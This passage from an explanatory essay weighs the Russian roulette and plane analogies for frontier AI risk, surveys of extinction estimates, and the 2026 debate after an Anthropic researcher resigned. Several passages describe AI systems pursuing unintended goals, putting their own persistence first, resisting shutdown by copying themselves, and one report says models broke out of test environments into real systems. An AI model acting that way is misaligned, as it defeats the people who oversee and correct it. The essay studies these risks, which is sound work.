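# The Russian roulette analogy for frontier AI development and its rebuttals

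## What does the comparison with Russian roulette claim, and who makes it?

In Russian roulette, a player loads one round into a six-chamber revolver, spins the cylinder, holds the muzzle to their own head and pulls the trigger. Critics of the companies that build the most capable AI systems compare what those companies are doing to this game. They argue that advanced AI has some chance of killing every human being, that people inside the companies know this, and that continuing to build it is therefore about as defensible as pulling the trigger. The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, thinks the comparison is misplaced and prefers to compare AI development to risky surgery.

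### The odds of the game

If the spin is fair, every chamber is equally likely to stop under the hammer, so one pull has a one in six (16.7 percent) chance of killing the player. A player who spins again before each pull survives *k* pulls with probability (5/6)^*k*, or 69 percent for two pulls and 48 percent for four. Without further spins, the risk on each pull rises from one in six to one in five, then one in four, until death is certain on the sixth.

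Many of the figures people quote for AI are lower than 16.7 percent. A probability *p* corresponds to one loaded chamber in 1/*p*, so 5 percent is one in twenty and 10 percent is one in ten. The table also shows how many pulls it takes, with a new spin each time, for the total risk to reach that of one pull in the ordinary game.

| Chance of death per pull | Loaded chambers | Pulls until the total risk reaches one in six |
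|---|---|---|
| 1 percent | 1 in 100 | 19 |
| 5 percent | 1 in 20 | 4 |
| 10 percent | 1 in 10 | 2 |
| 16.7 percent | 1 in 6 | 1 |

Repeated pulls matter because it is unclear whether building advanced AI is one pull or several. If the danger lies only in the arrival of the first system able to overpower humanity, a 5 percent estimate is less than a third of the one-in-six risk from a single pull. If each new generation of systems brings its own 5 percent risk, the total passes one in six at the fourth generation. Estimates for AI also cover a period of time, whereas a pull is over in an instant, and a 10 percent risk over ten years means a much higher risk per year than 10 percent over a hundred.

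### The player and the bullet

The players in the comparison are frontier AI developers, the companies that build the most capable AI systems of their time. The two that matter most here are OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which former OpenAI staff founded in 2021. The bullet is superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds humans at nearly all intellectual tasks. Writers who say "AGI" (artificial general intelligence) in these arguments usually mean superintelligence or the step just before it.

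Such a system might kill people because it may pursue a different goal from the one its developers intended. Developers do not write a modern AI system's behaviour line by line. They train it on large amounts of data and then examine the result only shallowly. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, conceded in September 2026 that researchers understand only "a tiny fraction" of what happens inside their models, as Olson (2026) reported in *Anthropic's AI apocalypse warning is much too weak*. Menezes (2016), in *Non-Evolutionary Superintelligences Do Nothing, Eventually*, described two ways a mismatch between intended and actual goals could end badly. The system may put its own persistence above every other consideration, or it may satisfy its stated goal through a loophole too complex for any human to foresee.

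Neither fault would matter much in a weak system, because people could switch it off. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, said on a World Economic Forum podcast that systems more capable than people in every relevant respect would in a real sense be more powerful than people, who would then have to keep power over them forever. *Alignment* is researchers' term for the task of giving AI the goals that people actually want it to have. Many researchers also worry about recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system designs better versions of itself, because AI could then surpass people before anyone has solved alignment.

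### The comparison as an argument

Nobody needs persuading that Russian roulette is a bad idea. That is the attraction of the comparison, since it lets a critic apply a settled verdict to an unsettled case. The verdict carries over only as far as the two cases share whatever makes the game a bad idea, and five features seem to do that work:

1. The odds are roughly known, because the player can count the chambers.
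2. The reward is trivial, at most a wager or a reputation for nerve.
3. Not playing is safe.
4. The player can put the gun down, and the danger then ends.
5. The loss is total, with no second attempt.

If building superintelligence shares these five features with Russian roulette, it should be judged the same way. Few critics state the argument this explicitly, and some people who use the comparison would not accept all five.

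The comparison makes estimates of AI risk seem more precise than they are. A revolver's construction fixes the odds in Russian roulette, so people who inspect the same gun will agree on them. Nobody can work out the odds for AI this way, and the available figures are judgments, whether they come from surveys or from single researchers. This doesn't necessarily defeat the argument, because a person who suspects that a gun is loaded but doesn't know how many rounds it holds has, if anything, more reason to leave it alone.

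The comparison is stranger when it comes to the reward, because Russell, its most prominent user, does not think the reward is small. *The Man Who Wrote The Book On AI* (2025), Shortform's summary of a podcast interview with him, reports that he cited an estimated 15 quadrillion dollars of potential economic value and described it as a magnet that pulls companies towards speed. He can still call the game indefensible, but unlike a critic of actual Russian roulette, he has to argue either that no prize would justify the risk or that the companies collect the prize while everyone else shares the danger.

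Someone who declines to play Russian roulette goes back to a life with a much lower risk of death. Bostrom puts the annual mortality of healthy people in their early twenties in developed countries at 0.05 to 0.08 percent. At 0.07 percent a year, a person would take about 260 years to face the same total risk as one pull of the trigger. Bostrom's main objection to the analogy is that humanity has no such safe life to go back to, since people keep dying of age and disease and the species faces other threats.

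Russell reports that the executives in the analogy do not believe they can stop. He told NDTV, the Indian broadcaster, that nearly all the leading chief executives admit an enormous risk to humanity and say in private that they wish they could stop. In an interview with Whitworth (2025), *We could coexist with superintelligent AI. But we don't understand the risks*, he described one unnamed chief executive who is frightened of a machine running amok but thinks that rivals would overtake any company that slowed down. These are second-hand accounts of private conversations, and executives have an obvious motive to present their choices as forced. Still, if the accounts are right, a company that stopped on its own would end its own contribution to the risk but leave the risk from its rivals in place.

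The last similarity, total loss, fits extinction well but other outcomes less well. Bostrom points out that it is far from certain that everyone would die even if someone deployed a misaligned superintelligence, so an estimate of the risk of losing control is not an estimate of the risk of extinction. The analogy also understates how bad extinction would be, because other people survive when a player dies in Russian roulette.

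In Russian roulette the player aims at their own head, but in Russell's version the gun is aimed at other people who haven't consented. According to the transcript in StationLM's *The Diary Of A CEO with Steven Bartlett*, Russell told the podcast in December 2025 that the companies come into people's houses without permission, "putting a gun to the head of our children", and pull the trigger. This is closer to firing a partly loaded revolver at a stranger, which most people would judge far more harshly than a reckless bet with one's own life. The argument also depends less on the size of the reward, because a gain to the person holding the gun does little to excuse the act. Whether the lack of consent settles the matter is a separate dispute.

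### From Ord's one in six to Russell's charge against governments

The best-known number in this debate comes from the philosopher Toby Ord, who estimated in *The Precipice* (2020) that the chance of an existential catastrophe within the next hundred years was about one in six, and remarked that these are the odds of Russian roulette. Ord defines an existential catastrophe as any event that permanently destroys humanity's long-term potential, which includes extinction but also a collapse of civilization with no possible recovery. The estimate combines every source of danger, including engineered pandemics and nuclear war. AI that escapes human control was the largest single source, at about one in ten, so quoting one in six as Ord's figure for AI overstates it by two thirds. The player in Ord's version is humanity as a whole rather than a particular company, and Ord's purpose was to persuade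 humanity to make its own protection a priority.

Three years later, Hunt and Yampolskiy (2023), in *Building Superintelligence Is Riskier Than Russian Roulette*, applied the comparison to AI developers and described much worse odds. Tam Hunt is a lawyer and philosopher, and Roman Yampolskiy is a computer scientist at the University of Louisville. They think even the safer kinds of AI they can imagine amount to Russian roulette with humanity, "but with a live round in almost every chamber". They give no percentage, but five live rounds in a six-chamber revolver would mean an 83 percent chance of the gun firing.

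Hunt and Yampolskiy argue that to control a superintelligence, people would have to explain its choices, predict them, and verify both the explanations and the predictions. They say people cannot explain the choices because present systems are black boxes, and cannot predict them because anyone who could foresee how a superintelligence will pursue its goals would have to be as intelligent as it is. Without explanations or predictions, people would have nothing to verify. Switching the system off would not work either, they argue, since it would exist in many copies and would anticipate the attempt. They conclude that the problem of controlling self-improving AI has no solution. They want a pause, and say nobody needs superintelligence in a hurry.

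The argument does not fully support its conclusion. A spectator can be confident that a strong chess program will beat an amateur without foreseeing any of its moves, so it is sometimes possible to predict an outcome without knowing how it will come about. And even if nobody can ever prove a superintelligence safe, that shows only that some chambers may be loaded. To conclude that almost every chamber is loaded, Hunt and Yampolskiy need a further premise, that a stronger entity left to itself will usually crush a weaker one. They support it with the history of humans and other species, which is suggestive, but in no earlier encounter had the weaker party designed the stronger one. Their essay is better read as an argument against trusting any assurance of safety than as an estimate of the odds.

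Russell has used the comparison repeatedly. As an example of the view he rejects, Bostrom cites Russell's remarks at a media roundtable in Geneva on 18 April 2024. On the December 2025 podcast, Russell called the odds "worse than playing Russian roulette", even by the developers' own account. That is right only if the developers' estimates exceed 16.7 percent, and not every estimate from inside the companies clearly does.

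In February 2026, at the AI Impact Summit in New Delhi, Russell directed the comparison at a new target, governments. He said in an interview, published in Courthouse News' *AI 'arms race' risks human extinction, warns top computing expert*, that governments which let private entities "play Russian roulette with every human being on earth" commit "a total dereliction of duty". He believes each of the leading chief executives wants to disarm but cannot do so "unilaterally", because investors would dismiss anyone who tried. To show the scale of the race, Bove (2026) reports in *Big Tech execs playing 'Russian roulette' in the AI arms race* that analysts expect AI capital spending in the United States alone to exceed 600 billion dollars in the year.

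Russell's charge against governments is harder to answer than the other versions. Accusing a company achieves little if no company can stop alone, but a government can stop every company on its territory at once, and several governments together can stop more. The reply that rivals would carry on therefore doesn't fully answer his charge. However, the charge depends on governments being able to agree, and three earlier summits had produced only voluntary commitments from technology companies.

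### "Gambling with our lives": September 2026

The argument reached its largest audience when Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, resigned from Anthropic on September 8, 2026 and gave his reasons in seven posts on X. He had worked on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from very large amounts of data, for about three years, first at OpenAI and then for roughly four months at Anthropic. He wrote that both companies were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". The first post had 169 million views within five days, according to *I Agree With Jacob* by the blogger paddo (2026).

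According to *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026), Coxon thought the companies' safety work was inadequate to the pressure of the race, though he did not call it fake. He argued that researchers see the hazards but continue because they expect a competitor to move faster if they stop, and that private companies should not be making this decision alone. "Gambling" is a looser word than "Russian roulette" because it leaves open the odds and the prize, both of which can be favorable. Coxon and Russell share the complaint about whose lives are at stake.

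Stanciuc reports that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, wrote in reply that Coxon was correct and that people there "earnestly believe AI could kill all humans". Hubinger put the probability above 10 percent over the next ten years, which is equivalent to one round in a revolver with ten chambers or fewer. He added that Anthropic was trying its best but did not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence. Ord also put the risk from AI at about one in ten, but over a century. Spread evenly over those periods, Ord's figure comes to about 0.1 percent a year and Hubinger's minimum to about 1 percent a year, and Hubinger defines the outcome more narrowly.

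The exchange is good evidence that people close to the work believe the danger is real, but much weaker evidence about the size of the danger. Hubinger's number is a personal estimate that did not follow from a new finding. *The AI safety vibe shift* (Newton, 2026) notes that he had issued such warnings for years, including in a 2022 talk. Samuel Marks, another Anthropic researcher, wrote that concern generally rises with seniority, but this is one employee's impression of his colleagues. It is also reasonable to suspect the motives behind the warnings, since both companies were preparing to sell shares to the public and a terrifying product can sound like a valuable one. Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026) records this suspicion along with Coxon's denial that his warning was a "marketing stunt". *The AI extinction warning that split Silicon Valley* (Constantin, 2026) reports that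 Coxon told Axios he had left two months before his equity would have vested.

Amodei said on CNN that he agreed with Coxon much more than he disagreed, but they disagreed about the remedy. Coxon thought a fix might require a temporary ban on improving models' capabilities, while Amodei, in an essay published the day before, proposed pacing development without halting it. Reactions in Washington were further apart. Constantin reports that a Pentagon official dismissed the warning as a "doom loop". Earlier that month, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar had announced a bill to ban superintelligence and temporarily pause advanced AI development, roughly the kind of action Russell had accused governments of neglecting.

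### Replies to the September warning

Other commentators denied that the gun was loaded in the way Hubinger described. A single figure for extinction combines several probabilities, and it helps to separate them:

P(extinction) = P(someone builds superintelligence) × P(it escapes control, if built) × P(everyone dies, if it escapes)

Purely as an illustration, values of 50, 50 and 40 percent multiply to 10 percent. If any factor is tiny, the product is tiny too.

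In *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm* (2026), the computer scientist Cal Newport disputes the first factor. He maintains that nobody knows how to build superintelligence, that it may not be possible, and that larger language models will not be nearly enough. The companies expect AI to do much of the remaining design work itself, which Newport dismisses as an idea futurists have been peddling since the 1960s. But an old idea is not necessarily false, and not knowing how to build superintelligence today does not reduce the chance of building it to zero. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) answers a similar dismissal by pointing to viruses, which people found hard to conceive of before modern medicine but which have since made biological warfare a real risk.

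In his first response to Hubinger, *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay* (2026), Newport accuses the companies' employees of announcing that they are building what they regard as a weapon of mass destruction, with no interest in stopping. In his view, the real hazard is one narrow type of AI agent. An AI agent is an ordinary program that repeatedly prompts a language model for the next step and carries it out. Most agents are harmless, but the dangerous ones have hacking tools, a model with its guardrails removed and few checks on their actions, and they run for days without supervision. That summer, OpenAI and Anthropic had both disclosed that models broke out of test environments and gained unauthorized access to real computer systems.

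Newport compares OpenAI's part in this to sending a fleet of experimental self-driving cars onto a highway in the hope that one will avoid crashing long enough to win a navigation challenge. This involves likely but limited harm to bystanders, whereas Russian roulette involves an unlikely but total loss. The comparison also implies that the companies could easily stop, and Newport thinks dropping these agents would have almost no effect on their projected revenue.

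Marcus (2026), in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*, likewise rejects extinction by 2030 but credits Coxon with showing what people at the two companies think. The journalist Carl Franzen (2026), in *Why I'm not worried about AI killing us all*, grants that very powerful AI may arrive. He believes that an AI able to threaten humanity would also be intelligent enough to value it, and that if it did not, people would have comparably powerful AI systems on their side. He worries more about humans using AI against other humans. His first claim assumes that intelligence brings goodwill, and the case for alarm depends on that being false. His second claim is stronger, but it requires the defending systems to be under control when the hostile one is not.

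Benthall (2026) gives the most methodical reply, in *the potential of AI to cause human extinction (or similarly bad outcomes)*. He uses a standard formula that defines risk as the product of a hazard, the value exposed to it, and the vulnerability of what is exposed. In his view, the exposed value is enormous, but "AI" is too vague to serve as a hazard, and the warnings do not state the vulnerability. If AI led to extinction through an engineered virus, the virus would be the direct hazard, and virologists would be better placed than AI researchers to assess it. Benthall adds that if such a virus is feasible, someone might build it a little later without AI. This point is weaker than it seems, because the delay could be long enough to prepare vaccines and surveillance. It also does not apply to the scenario in which an AI system is itself the adversary. For that scenario, Benthall asks how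 vulnerable a diverse and resilient species would be to domination, a question he would put to social scientists and students of complex systems. In Russian roulette, the vulnerability is nearly total because a shot to the temple is almost certain to kill. Hubinger's 10 percent figure already includes some assumption about humanity's vulnerability, but his post does not state it separately.

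## Where do the odds of extinction come from, and how firm are they?

The percentages in this debate are judgments, because AI risk can't be calculated the way Russian roulette odds can, by counting the rounds in the revolver. People who quote these percentages often leave out the details needed to interpret them.

To interpret a probability of disaster, readers need to know what outcome it covers, over what period, and under what condition. The outcome might be the death of everyone, a permanent loss of human control, or just a very bad result. The period might be ten years, a century or the whole future. Some people estimate the overall risk from AI, while others estimate the risk if somebody builds superintelligence. Suppose someone thinks superintelligence has a 50 percent chance of arriving and a 10 percent chance of killing everyone if it does, and that weaker AI poses no such danger.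 That person can truthfully put the risk at 10 percent if superintelligence arrives, or 5 percent overall.

The figures quoted in the news measure different things. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) puts Geoffrey Hinton's 10 to 20 percent next to Dario Amodei's 25 percent. Hinton, a Nobel laureate and pioneer of neural networks, was estimating the chance that AI causes human extinction. Amodei was estimating the chance that things go "really, really badly", which covers far more than extinction. Both figures circulate as "p(doom)", an informal term for a person's estimate of the probability that AI ends in disaster. The campaign group PauseAI warns in its *List of p(doom) values* that people define doom differently and often give no time horizon. A similar list in *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) runs from under 0.01 percent for the computer scientist Yann LeCun to 99.9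 percent for Roman Yampolskiy. Axios adds that inside an AI company, 10 percent can be shorthand for enormous uncertainty. A speaker who uses it that way is not reporting a calculated probability.

One alternative is to look for a base rate in similar past cases. Freitas Groff (2023) did this with precedents such as the impact of human intelligence and of corporations. The resulting estimates of the probability that AI causes human extinction by 2070 range from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 6, depending on how one interprets and combines the precedents. The highest estimate equals the odds of dying from one pull of the trigger in Russian roulette and is more than 1,600 times the lowest.

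### The AI Impacts surveys

The most quoted group estimates come from AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace that has surveyed published AI researchers since 2016. In 2022 Grace's team wrote to 4,271 people who had published at NeurIPS or ICML, two leading machine-learning conferences, and 738 (17 percent) replied.

The team asked some respondents how likely future AI advances were to cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". It asked others a narrower question, about "human inability to control future advanced AI systems" causing the same outcome. The median answer was 5 percent for the general question (149 answers) and 10 percent for the narrower one (162 answers).

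The loss-of-control result became the claim that half of AI researchers see at least a 10 percent chance of human extinction, and campaigners turned that claim into a slogan about boarding a plane. The "half" was about 80 of 162 respondents, and their answers covered disempowerment as well as extinction. AI Impacts' *FAQ*, which Grace wrote, explains that the numbers are small because each version of the question went to a random group of respondents, not because most people skipped it. Each group is therefore a fair sample of everyone who took part. That is a good answer, though with 162 respondents, chance alone could still move a share of one half by about 8 percentage points either way.

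The median was higher for the loss-of-control version of the question, which should be no more likely than the general version because losing control of AI is only one of the ways AI could end or disempower humanity. Different people answered the two versions, so no one necessarily contradicted themselves, but the gap suggests that naming a mechanism makes the outcome feel more likely.

Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024), in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, report a much larger repeat in autumn 2023. They wrote to about 20,000 authors from six publication venues, offered $50 each, and received 2,778 responses, a rate of 15 percent. The medians were again 5 percent for the general version and 10 percent for loss of control. A new version, which asked about the next 100 years, also had a median of 5 percent. In the later journal article, Grace, Sandkühler and Stewart report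 that between 38 and 51 percent of respondents, depending on the question, saw at least a 10 percent chance of an outcome as bad as extinction.

The median doesn't show how widely the answers varied. Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, reanalyzed the 1,321 answers to the general version of the question and found that the middle 90 percent ranged from 0 to 70 percent. A minority of very high answers raised the mean to 16.2 percent, almost exactly the odds of Russian roulette. A writer who cites the median will therefore report that these researchers put the risk from AI at less than a third of the risk of one pull of the trigger, while a writer who cites the mean will report that they put the two risks about level.

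AI Impacts has since published a fourth survey, *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. According to Globaia's *How It Could Go*, the team ran it in December 2024, and the median answer doubled to 10 percent on a question that set no end date. Those answers are now two years old, and AI has advanced a great deal since.

### Who replied, and what the questions suggested to them

Critics of the 2023 survey objected to both the questions and the sample. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* quotes Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, who read the questions and declined to take part. He thought many of them came from an "AI-doomer, existential-risk perspective", and he disliked being told to assume that machines would one day outperform humans at every task. Tim van Erven of the University of Amsterdam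 took part and regretted it, because the questions included no mechanism by which humanity would die. Margaret Mitchell of the AI company Hugging Face suspected that the people who answer such survey e-mails are junior or keen to be heard. Others pointed out that AI Impacts had received money from backers of effective altruism, a movement that treats AI as a leading threat to humanity.

Grace's strongest replies are to criticism of the sample. A review of 199 surveys found a median response rate of 26 percent, but an expected rate of only about 10 percent when more than 20,000 people are invited. The invitation described the topic as the future of AI progress and did not mention risk. About 95 percent of those who answered any question finished the survey, so few can have quit over the extinction questions. AI Impacts also found the same median of 5 percent among respondents who had given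 little or very little thought to the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines, so people already worried about the risk cannot have produced the headline figure.

In this last check, the least reflective group included people who could not remember ever thinking about the subject, yet its median was the same 5 percent as everyone else's. That figure can hardly have come from analysis in their case. People may write 5 percent when an outcome seems unlikely but not absurd.

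Other research suggests that the answer format greatly affects people's estimates. In one experiment, respondents first saw examples of rare events, such as a 1 in 300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, and then gave their answers in the form "1 in X". Their probabilities of extinction were nearly a million times lower than those of people who answered in the usual way. Grace replies that researchers have observed this effect only once, and that someone who means a tiny fraction of a percent would more likely type 0 or 1 than 5. She adds that many respondents gave answers well above 10 percent, which are hard to explain as attempts to express tiny probabilities. These are fair points, but even a much smaller effect would matter to an argument that depends on the difference between 5 percent and 0.5 percent.

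Grace concedes that she sees little reason to consider the forecasts highly reliable, and that she does not know how much of the probability refers to literal extinction. Some respondents wrote in comments that they had other disasters in mind. A headline that reports the median as a 5 percent chance of everyone dying therefore overstates what the researchers told her.

### Estimates from 2026

The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict, has tried to remove some of this vagueness. Its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) includes AI scientists, industry leaders, policy researchers, economists and people with strong forecasting records, according to its *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). Between May 19 and June 10, 2026, the institute asked the panel about an AI-related catastrophe, defined as the death, within five years, of more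 than 10% of the people alive at the start of that period. The institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) gives the median expert's probabilities for two scenarios.

| AI progress up to 2030 | Catastrophe by 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow (AI is a capable assistant to human workers) | 0.08 percent | 1 percent | 2 percent |
| Rapid (AI matches or surpasses the best humans at cognitive and physical tasks) | 1 percent | 5 percent | 10 percent |

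The rapid scenario fits the Russian roulette analogy better, because the bullet in the analogy is an AI that outperforms people at nearly everything. In that scenario, the experts put the risk by 2100 at about 10 percent, or one loaded chamber in ten. But their estimate covers any event that kills at least 800 million people, not necessarily everyone, so an expert's probability of extinction should be lower. The estimates also depend on how fast AI progresses. If slow and rapid progress were the only possibilities and equally likely, the 2 percent risk under slow progress and the 10 percent risk under rapid progress would combine to 6 percent by 2100.

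The institute also asked about catastrophes from any cause. With rapid progress, the median expert put the risk at 15 percent by 2100, and the typical expert attributed about two thirds of the total risk to AI. For slow progress, the institute reports only AI's share, roughly 30 percent. Dividing the 2 percent risk from AI by that share suggests a total near 7 percent, though dividing medians may not give the actual median total.

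An earlier project by the same institute found that estimates vary widely between forecasters. Its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament ran from June to October 2022, ending a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT. Hadshar describes how 80 superforecasters (people with unusually good records on shorter-range questions) and 89 experts worked through four stages of forecasting and discussion. Globaia reports that the superforecasters put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 0.38 percent, while the AI experts put it at 3 percent. Excluding the few who answered zero, the middle 90 percent of individual answers ranged from about one in a million to 37 percent.

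People who work on the danger give much higher estimates. In February 2026, the organizers of the Summit on Existential Security, a small meeting for leaders in existential risk, asked attendees for the probability that humanity would go extinct or permanently lose power before 2100. Among the 59 who let the organizers publish their answers, the median was 25 percent and the mean 34 percent. The lowest answer was 5 percent, the same as the median among AI researchers in 2023. Few people devote a career to a threat they consider negligible, so the group was largely self-selected for high estimates. Some attendees distinguished between the two outcomes, and one put extinction below 10 percent but thought permanent disempowerment was a significant possibility.

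The estimate can be higher still depending on who answers. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that organizers of an event at Harvard University asked attendees almost the same question as Grace's before it began, and the median answer was between 40 and 60 percent.

A University College London survey, by contrast, seems to show little concern about existential risk. For *What are AI researchers worried about?*, O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) collected 4,260 usable responses from AI researchers in June and July 2024. They asked each person what "one thing" about AI worried them most and sorted the free-text answers into categories. Only 3 percent named existential risk, against 11 percent for malicious use, 10 percent for misuse and 9 percent for misinformation.

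That 3 percent is the share of researchers who named extinction as their biggest worry, not a probability of extinction. In principle, everyone in the sample could have put a 5 percent chance on extinction while nearly all of them worried more about something else, such as misinformation, which is already happening. The category was also narrow, because O'Donovan and colleagues counted worries about alignment and control separately, at 4 percent. Their result does show that extinction is not what most AI researchers think of first, so the AI Impacts median doesn't mean that the whole field is frightened.

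The survey's low response rate also weakens its sample. O'Donovan and colleagues put the rate at 7.6 percent and AI Impacts puts it at 4 percent, and both are right because they count different stages of the survey. About 7,600 of the 99,516 people invited started the questionnaire, and a little over 4 percent of those invited ended up in the final data.

Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, surveyed 111 AI experts and found two clusters of belief. One group sees AI as a tool that people can always switch off, and the other expects advanced systems to develop drives of their own, including self-preservation. The least worried experts knew the least about the basic concepts of AI safety. This might mean that the arguments persuade those who learn them, but it might just as easily mean that people who already find the danger plausible are more likely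 to read about it. A survey taken at one moment cannot show which explanation is right, and most of the safety researchers in this sample came from a single fellowship program.

### An unknown number of rounds

Suppose, then, that the player has no idea how many rounds the gun holds. It is tempting to treat this ignorance as a reason to discount the danger, on the ground that nobody has shown the gun to be loaded. For a single pull the inference fails. If P(n) is the player's probability that the six chambers hold n rounds, then

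P(death) = sum over n of P(n) × n/6

A player who thinks the gun equally likely to be empty or to hold two rounds has a chance of death of ½ × 0 + ½ × 2/6, which is one in six. That is the same risk as with one round for certain. (A player who pulls repeatedly is in a different position, because each survival is some evidence that the gun is empty.)

The same calculation applies to a single decision about AI. Someone who is 90 percent confident that the sceptics are right and the risk is practically zero, but gives the remaining 10 percent to a view that puts the risk at one in two, has an average estimate of 5 percent. To get below 1 percent, they would have to be more than 98 percent confident that the sceptics are right, which is a lot of confidence to have about a technology that does not exist yet.

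Averaging a crowd's opinions is less straightforward. If one forecaster gives 0.1 percent and another gives 50 percent, a listener who has no idea which is right should take the plain average, about 25 percent. If the listener thinks both are making noisy guesses from the same evidence, they may prefer to take the geometric mean of the odds, which gives about 3 percent. The formula is only as reliable as its weights, and for AI the choice of weights can change the answer eightfold.

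Sceptics go further and argue that these figures should not be averaged at all. Anyone can test a weather forecaster's 10 percent chance of rain by collecting a few hundred such forecasts and checking whether it rained on about a tenth of those days. Nobody can test estimates of human extinction this way, because extinction has never happened and would leave no one to check them. Dietterich doubts that most respondents carry out a careful risk analysis, and Grace's team did not ask them to justify their answers. On this view, a survey answer of 5 percent is not even a rough measurement of the danger.

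Agreement between estimates does not make them much more reliable either. Kauk put Grace's general question to 241 language models in November 2026, and their median answer was 10 percent, with far less spread than among the human researchers. About a fifth of the models' explanations mentioned surveys, experts or forecasters, and Kauk thinks the models were probably repeating published figures. People read those figures too, so estimates of 10 percent from several experts may not be independent evidence. LEAP members also answer questions that will be settled soon, such as how much money Americans will report losing to cybercrime in 2026. A good record on these would be a reason to trust the panel more, but it would not show that skill at predicting cybercrime carries over to predicting extinction.

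The sceptics are right that nobody should treat 5 percent as a measurement, but that doesn't justify developers acting as if the figure were zero. Grace argues that guessing is unavoidable, because a decision to rush a technology or to regulate it is already a bet on how dangerous it is. Someone who says the odds are unknowable cannot also call them low enough to accept, or worse than Russian roulette. A critic of AI development who takes that view has to argue instead from how an AI system might come to kill people and how well anyone could stop it. Dietterich similarly wants funders to pay for research that carefully assesses each risk and benefit, instead of another poll.

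## What do comparisons with boarding a risky plane add?

The best-known comparison with a plane appeared in the New York Times on March 24, 2023, ten days after OpenAI released GPT-4. In *You Can Have the Blue Pill or the Red Pill*, Harari, Harris and Raskin (2023) asked readers whether they would board a plane if half the engineers who built it said it had a 10 percent chance of crashing and killing everyone on it. They then cited the 2022 AI Impacts survey and wrote that technology companies were "caught in a race to put all of humanity on that plane". Yuval Noah Harari is a historian, and Tristan Harris and Aza Raskin founded the Center for Humane Technology, a campaign group.

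Harris and Raskin had already used the comparison in "The A.I. Dilemma", a talk they gave before GPT-4 came out. Harris quoted the same survey result, asked who would board a plane on those terms, and added that "we are rapidly onboarding people onto this plane". According to the Center for Humane Technology's *The AI Dilemma* (2023), they showed the slides to heads of institutions and major media organizations in three American cities. Lester Holt of NBC answered "Leave me at the gate!" when Raskin asked him the question in *AI ‘race to recklessness’ could have dire consequences*.

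The plane analogy fits the survey loosely. All the passengers die in a crash, while the survey question also covered permanent disempowerment, which Harris left out of the talk but which appeared in brackets in the Times essay. Most of the respondents had not built the systems that companies were releasing in 2023, and they were estimating what future AI might do. Someone who took their answers seriously could still have used GPT-4 without alarm. Raskin told the audience that a takeover by self-improving AI was a real concern but not what he and Harris had come to discuss. They mainly discussed how fast companies were releasing chatbots.

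People were still using the plane comparison in 2026. *I don’t want a ticket on AI Airlines!* (2026), a reader's letter in The Salt Lake Tribune, describes a ticket with a "10%-plus" chance of a fatal crash. In *Would You Board a Plane With a 10% Chance of Crashing?* (2026), BrooklynDad_Defiant! makes the same comparison but takes the odds from Geoffrey Hinton instead of the survey.

### From the revolver to the plane

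Unlike Russian roulette, a flight takes people somewhere they want to go, so a critic who uses this comparison can grant that AI may be useful. Harari and colleagues do grant it, and mention cancer treatment and new drugs. A plane also has builders, whose warning is more worrying than a bystander's because they ought to know how safe it is. The aviation industry has to prove its aircraft safe before it sells tickets, so a critic can ask AI companies to follow a rule that people already accept elsewhere. Finally, passengers can refuse to board, a feature that Harari and colleagues deliberately drop when they put all of humanity on the plane.

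The question "Would you board?" is still easy to answer, partly because staying at the airport is safe. Hardly anyone would accept a 10 percent chance of death to go on holiday, but people trying to leave a city under bombardment might. Like the Russian roulette analogy, the plane comparison works as an argument only if staying behind is safe.

The engineers' disagreement lowers the risk less than it seems to. If half of them put the risk of a crash at 10 percent and the other half are certain the plane is safe, a passenger who trusts both halves equally faces a 5 percent risk, which is far too high for any airline to sell tickets. *Australia's AI safety gap is 4,000 times bigger than you think* (Noetel, 2026) puts the risk of death on a commercial flight at 1 in 30 million. To consider the doubtful plane that safe, the passenger would have to put the chance that the worried engineers are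 right at no more than one in three million.

### Russell's plane that never lands

In Stuart Russell's version, as Whitworth paraphrases it, a future with AI more powerful than people is like the whole world getting on a plane that takes off and never lands. Whitworth quotes Russell directly as saying that the plane has to "work perfectly for ever, having never been tried or tested before", and that people can't board unless they are absolutely sure everyone has done their job.

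An ordinary flight endangers its passengers for a few hours, but on a flight that never ends, even a small constant risk makes a crash almost certain eventually. A risk of 0.1 percent a year adds up to about 10 percent over a century and 63 percent over a thousand years. The passengers have a good chance of surviving indefinitely only if the risk keeps falling, which might happen if the early years are the dangerous ones and well-behaved AI systems then help keep later ones safe.

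"Never tried or tested" is the more disputable half of Russell's description, since developers do test weaker systems and correct the faults they find. Russell must also claim that these tests reveal little about a system strong enough to overpower its testers, because that is the first system whose failure would be final.

Russell also estimates how safe the plane would have to be. He told Whitworth that if people accept a one in ten million chance of a nuclear meltdown per year, an acceptable chance of extinction must lie between one in 100 million and one in a billion, which makes present AI systems "100,000 to a million times too dangerous". He did not explain how he calculated that range, but Toby Ord's and Evan Hubinger's estimates imply yearly risks of about 0.1 and 1 percent, which are 100,000 and a million times the looser limit of one in 100 million.

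Doubts about those estimates hardly affect the comparison. Even if the true risk were a thousand times smaller than the lower estimate, it would still be a hundred times the limit. The limit itself is easier to dispute, because Russell takes it from an industry whose product has substitutes, and a technology that removed other dangers to humanity might justify a looser limit.

### Häggström's taxi

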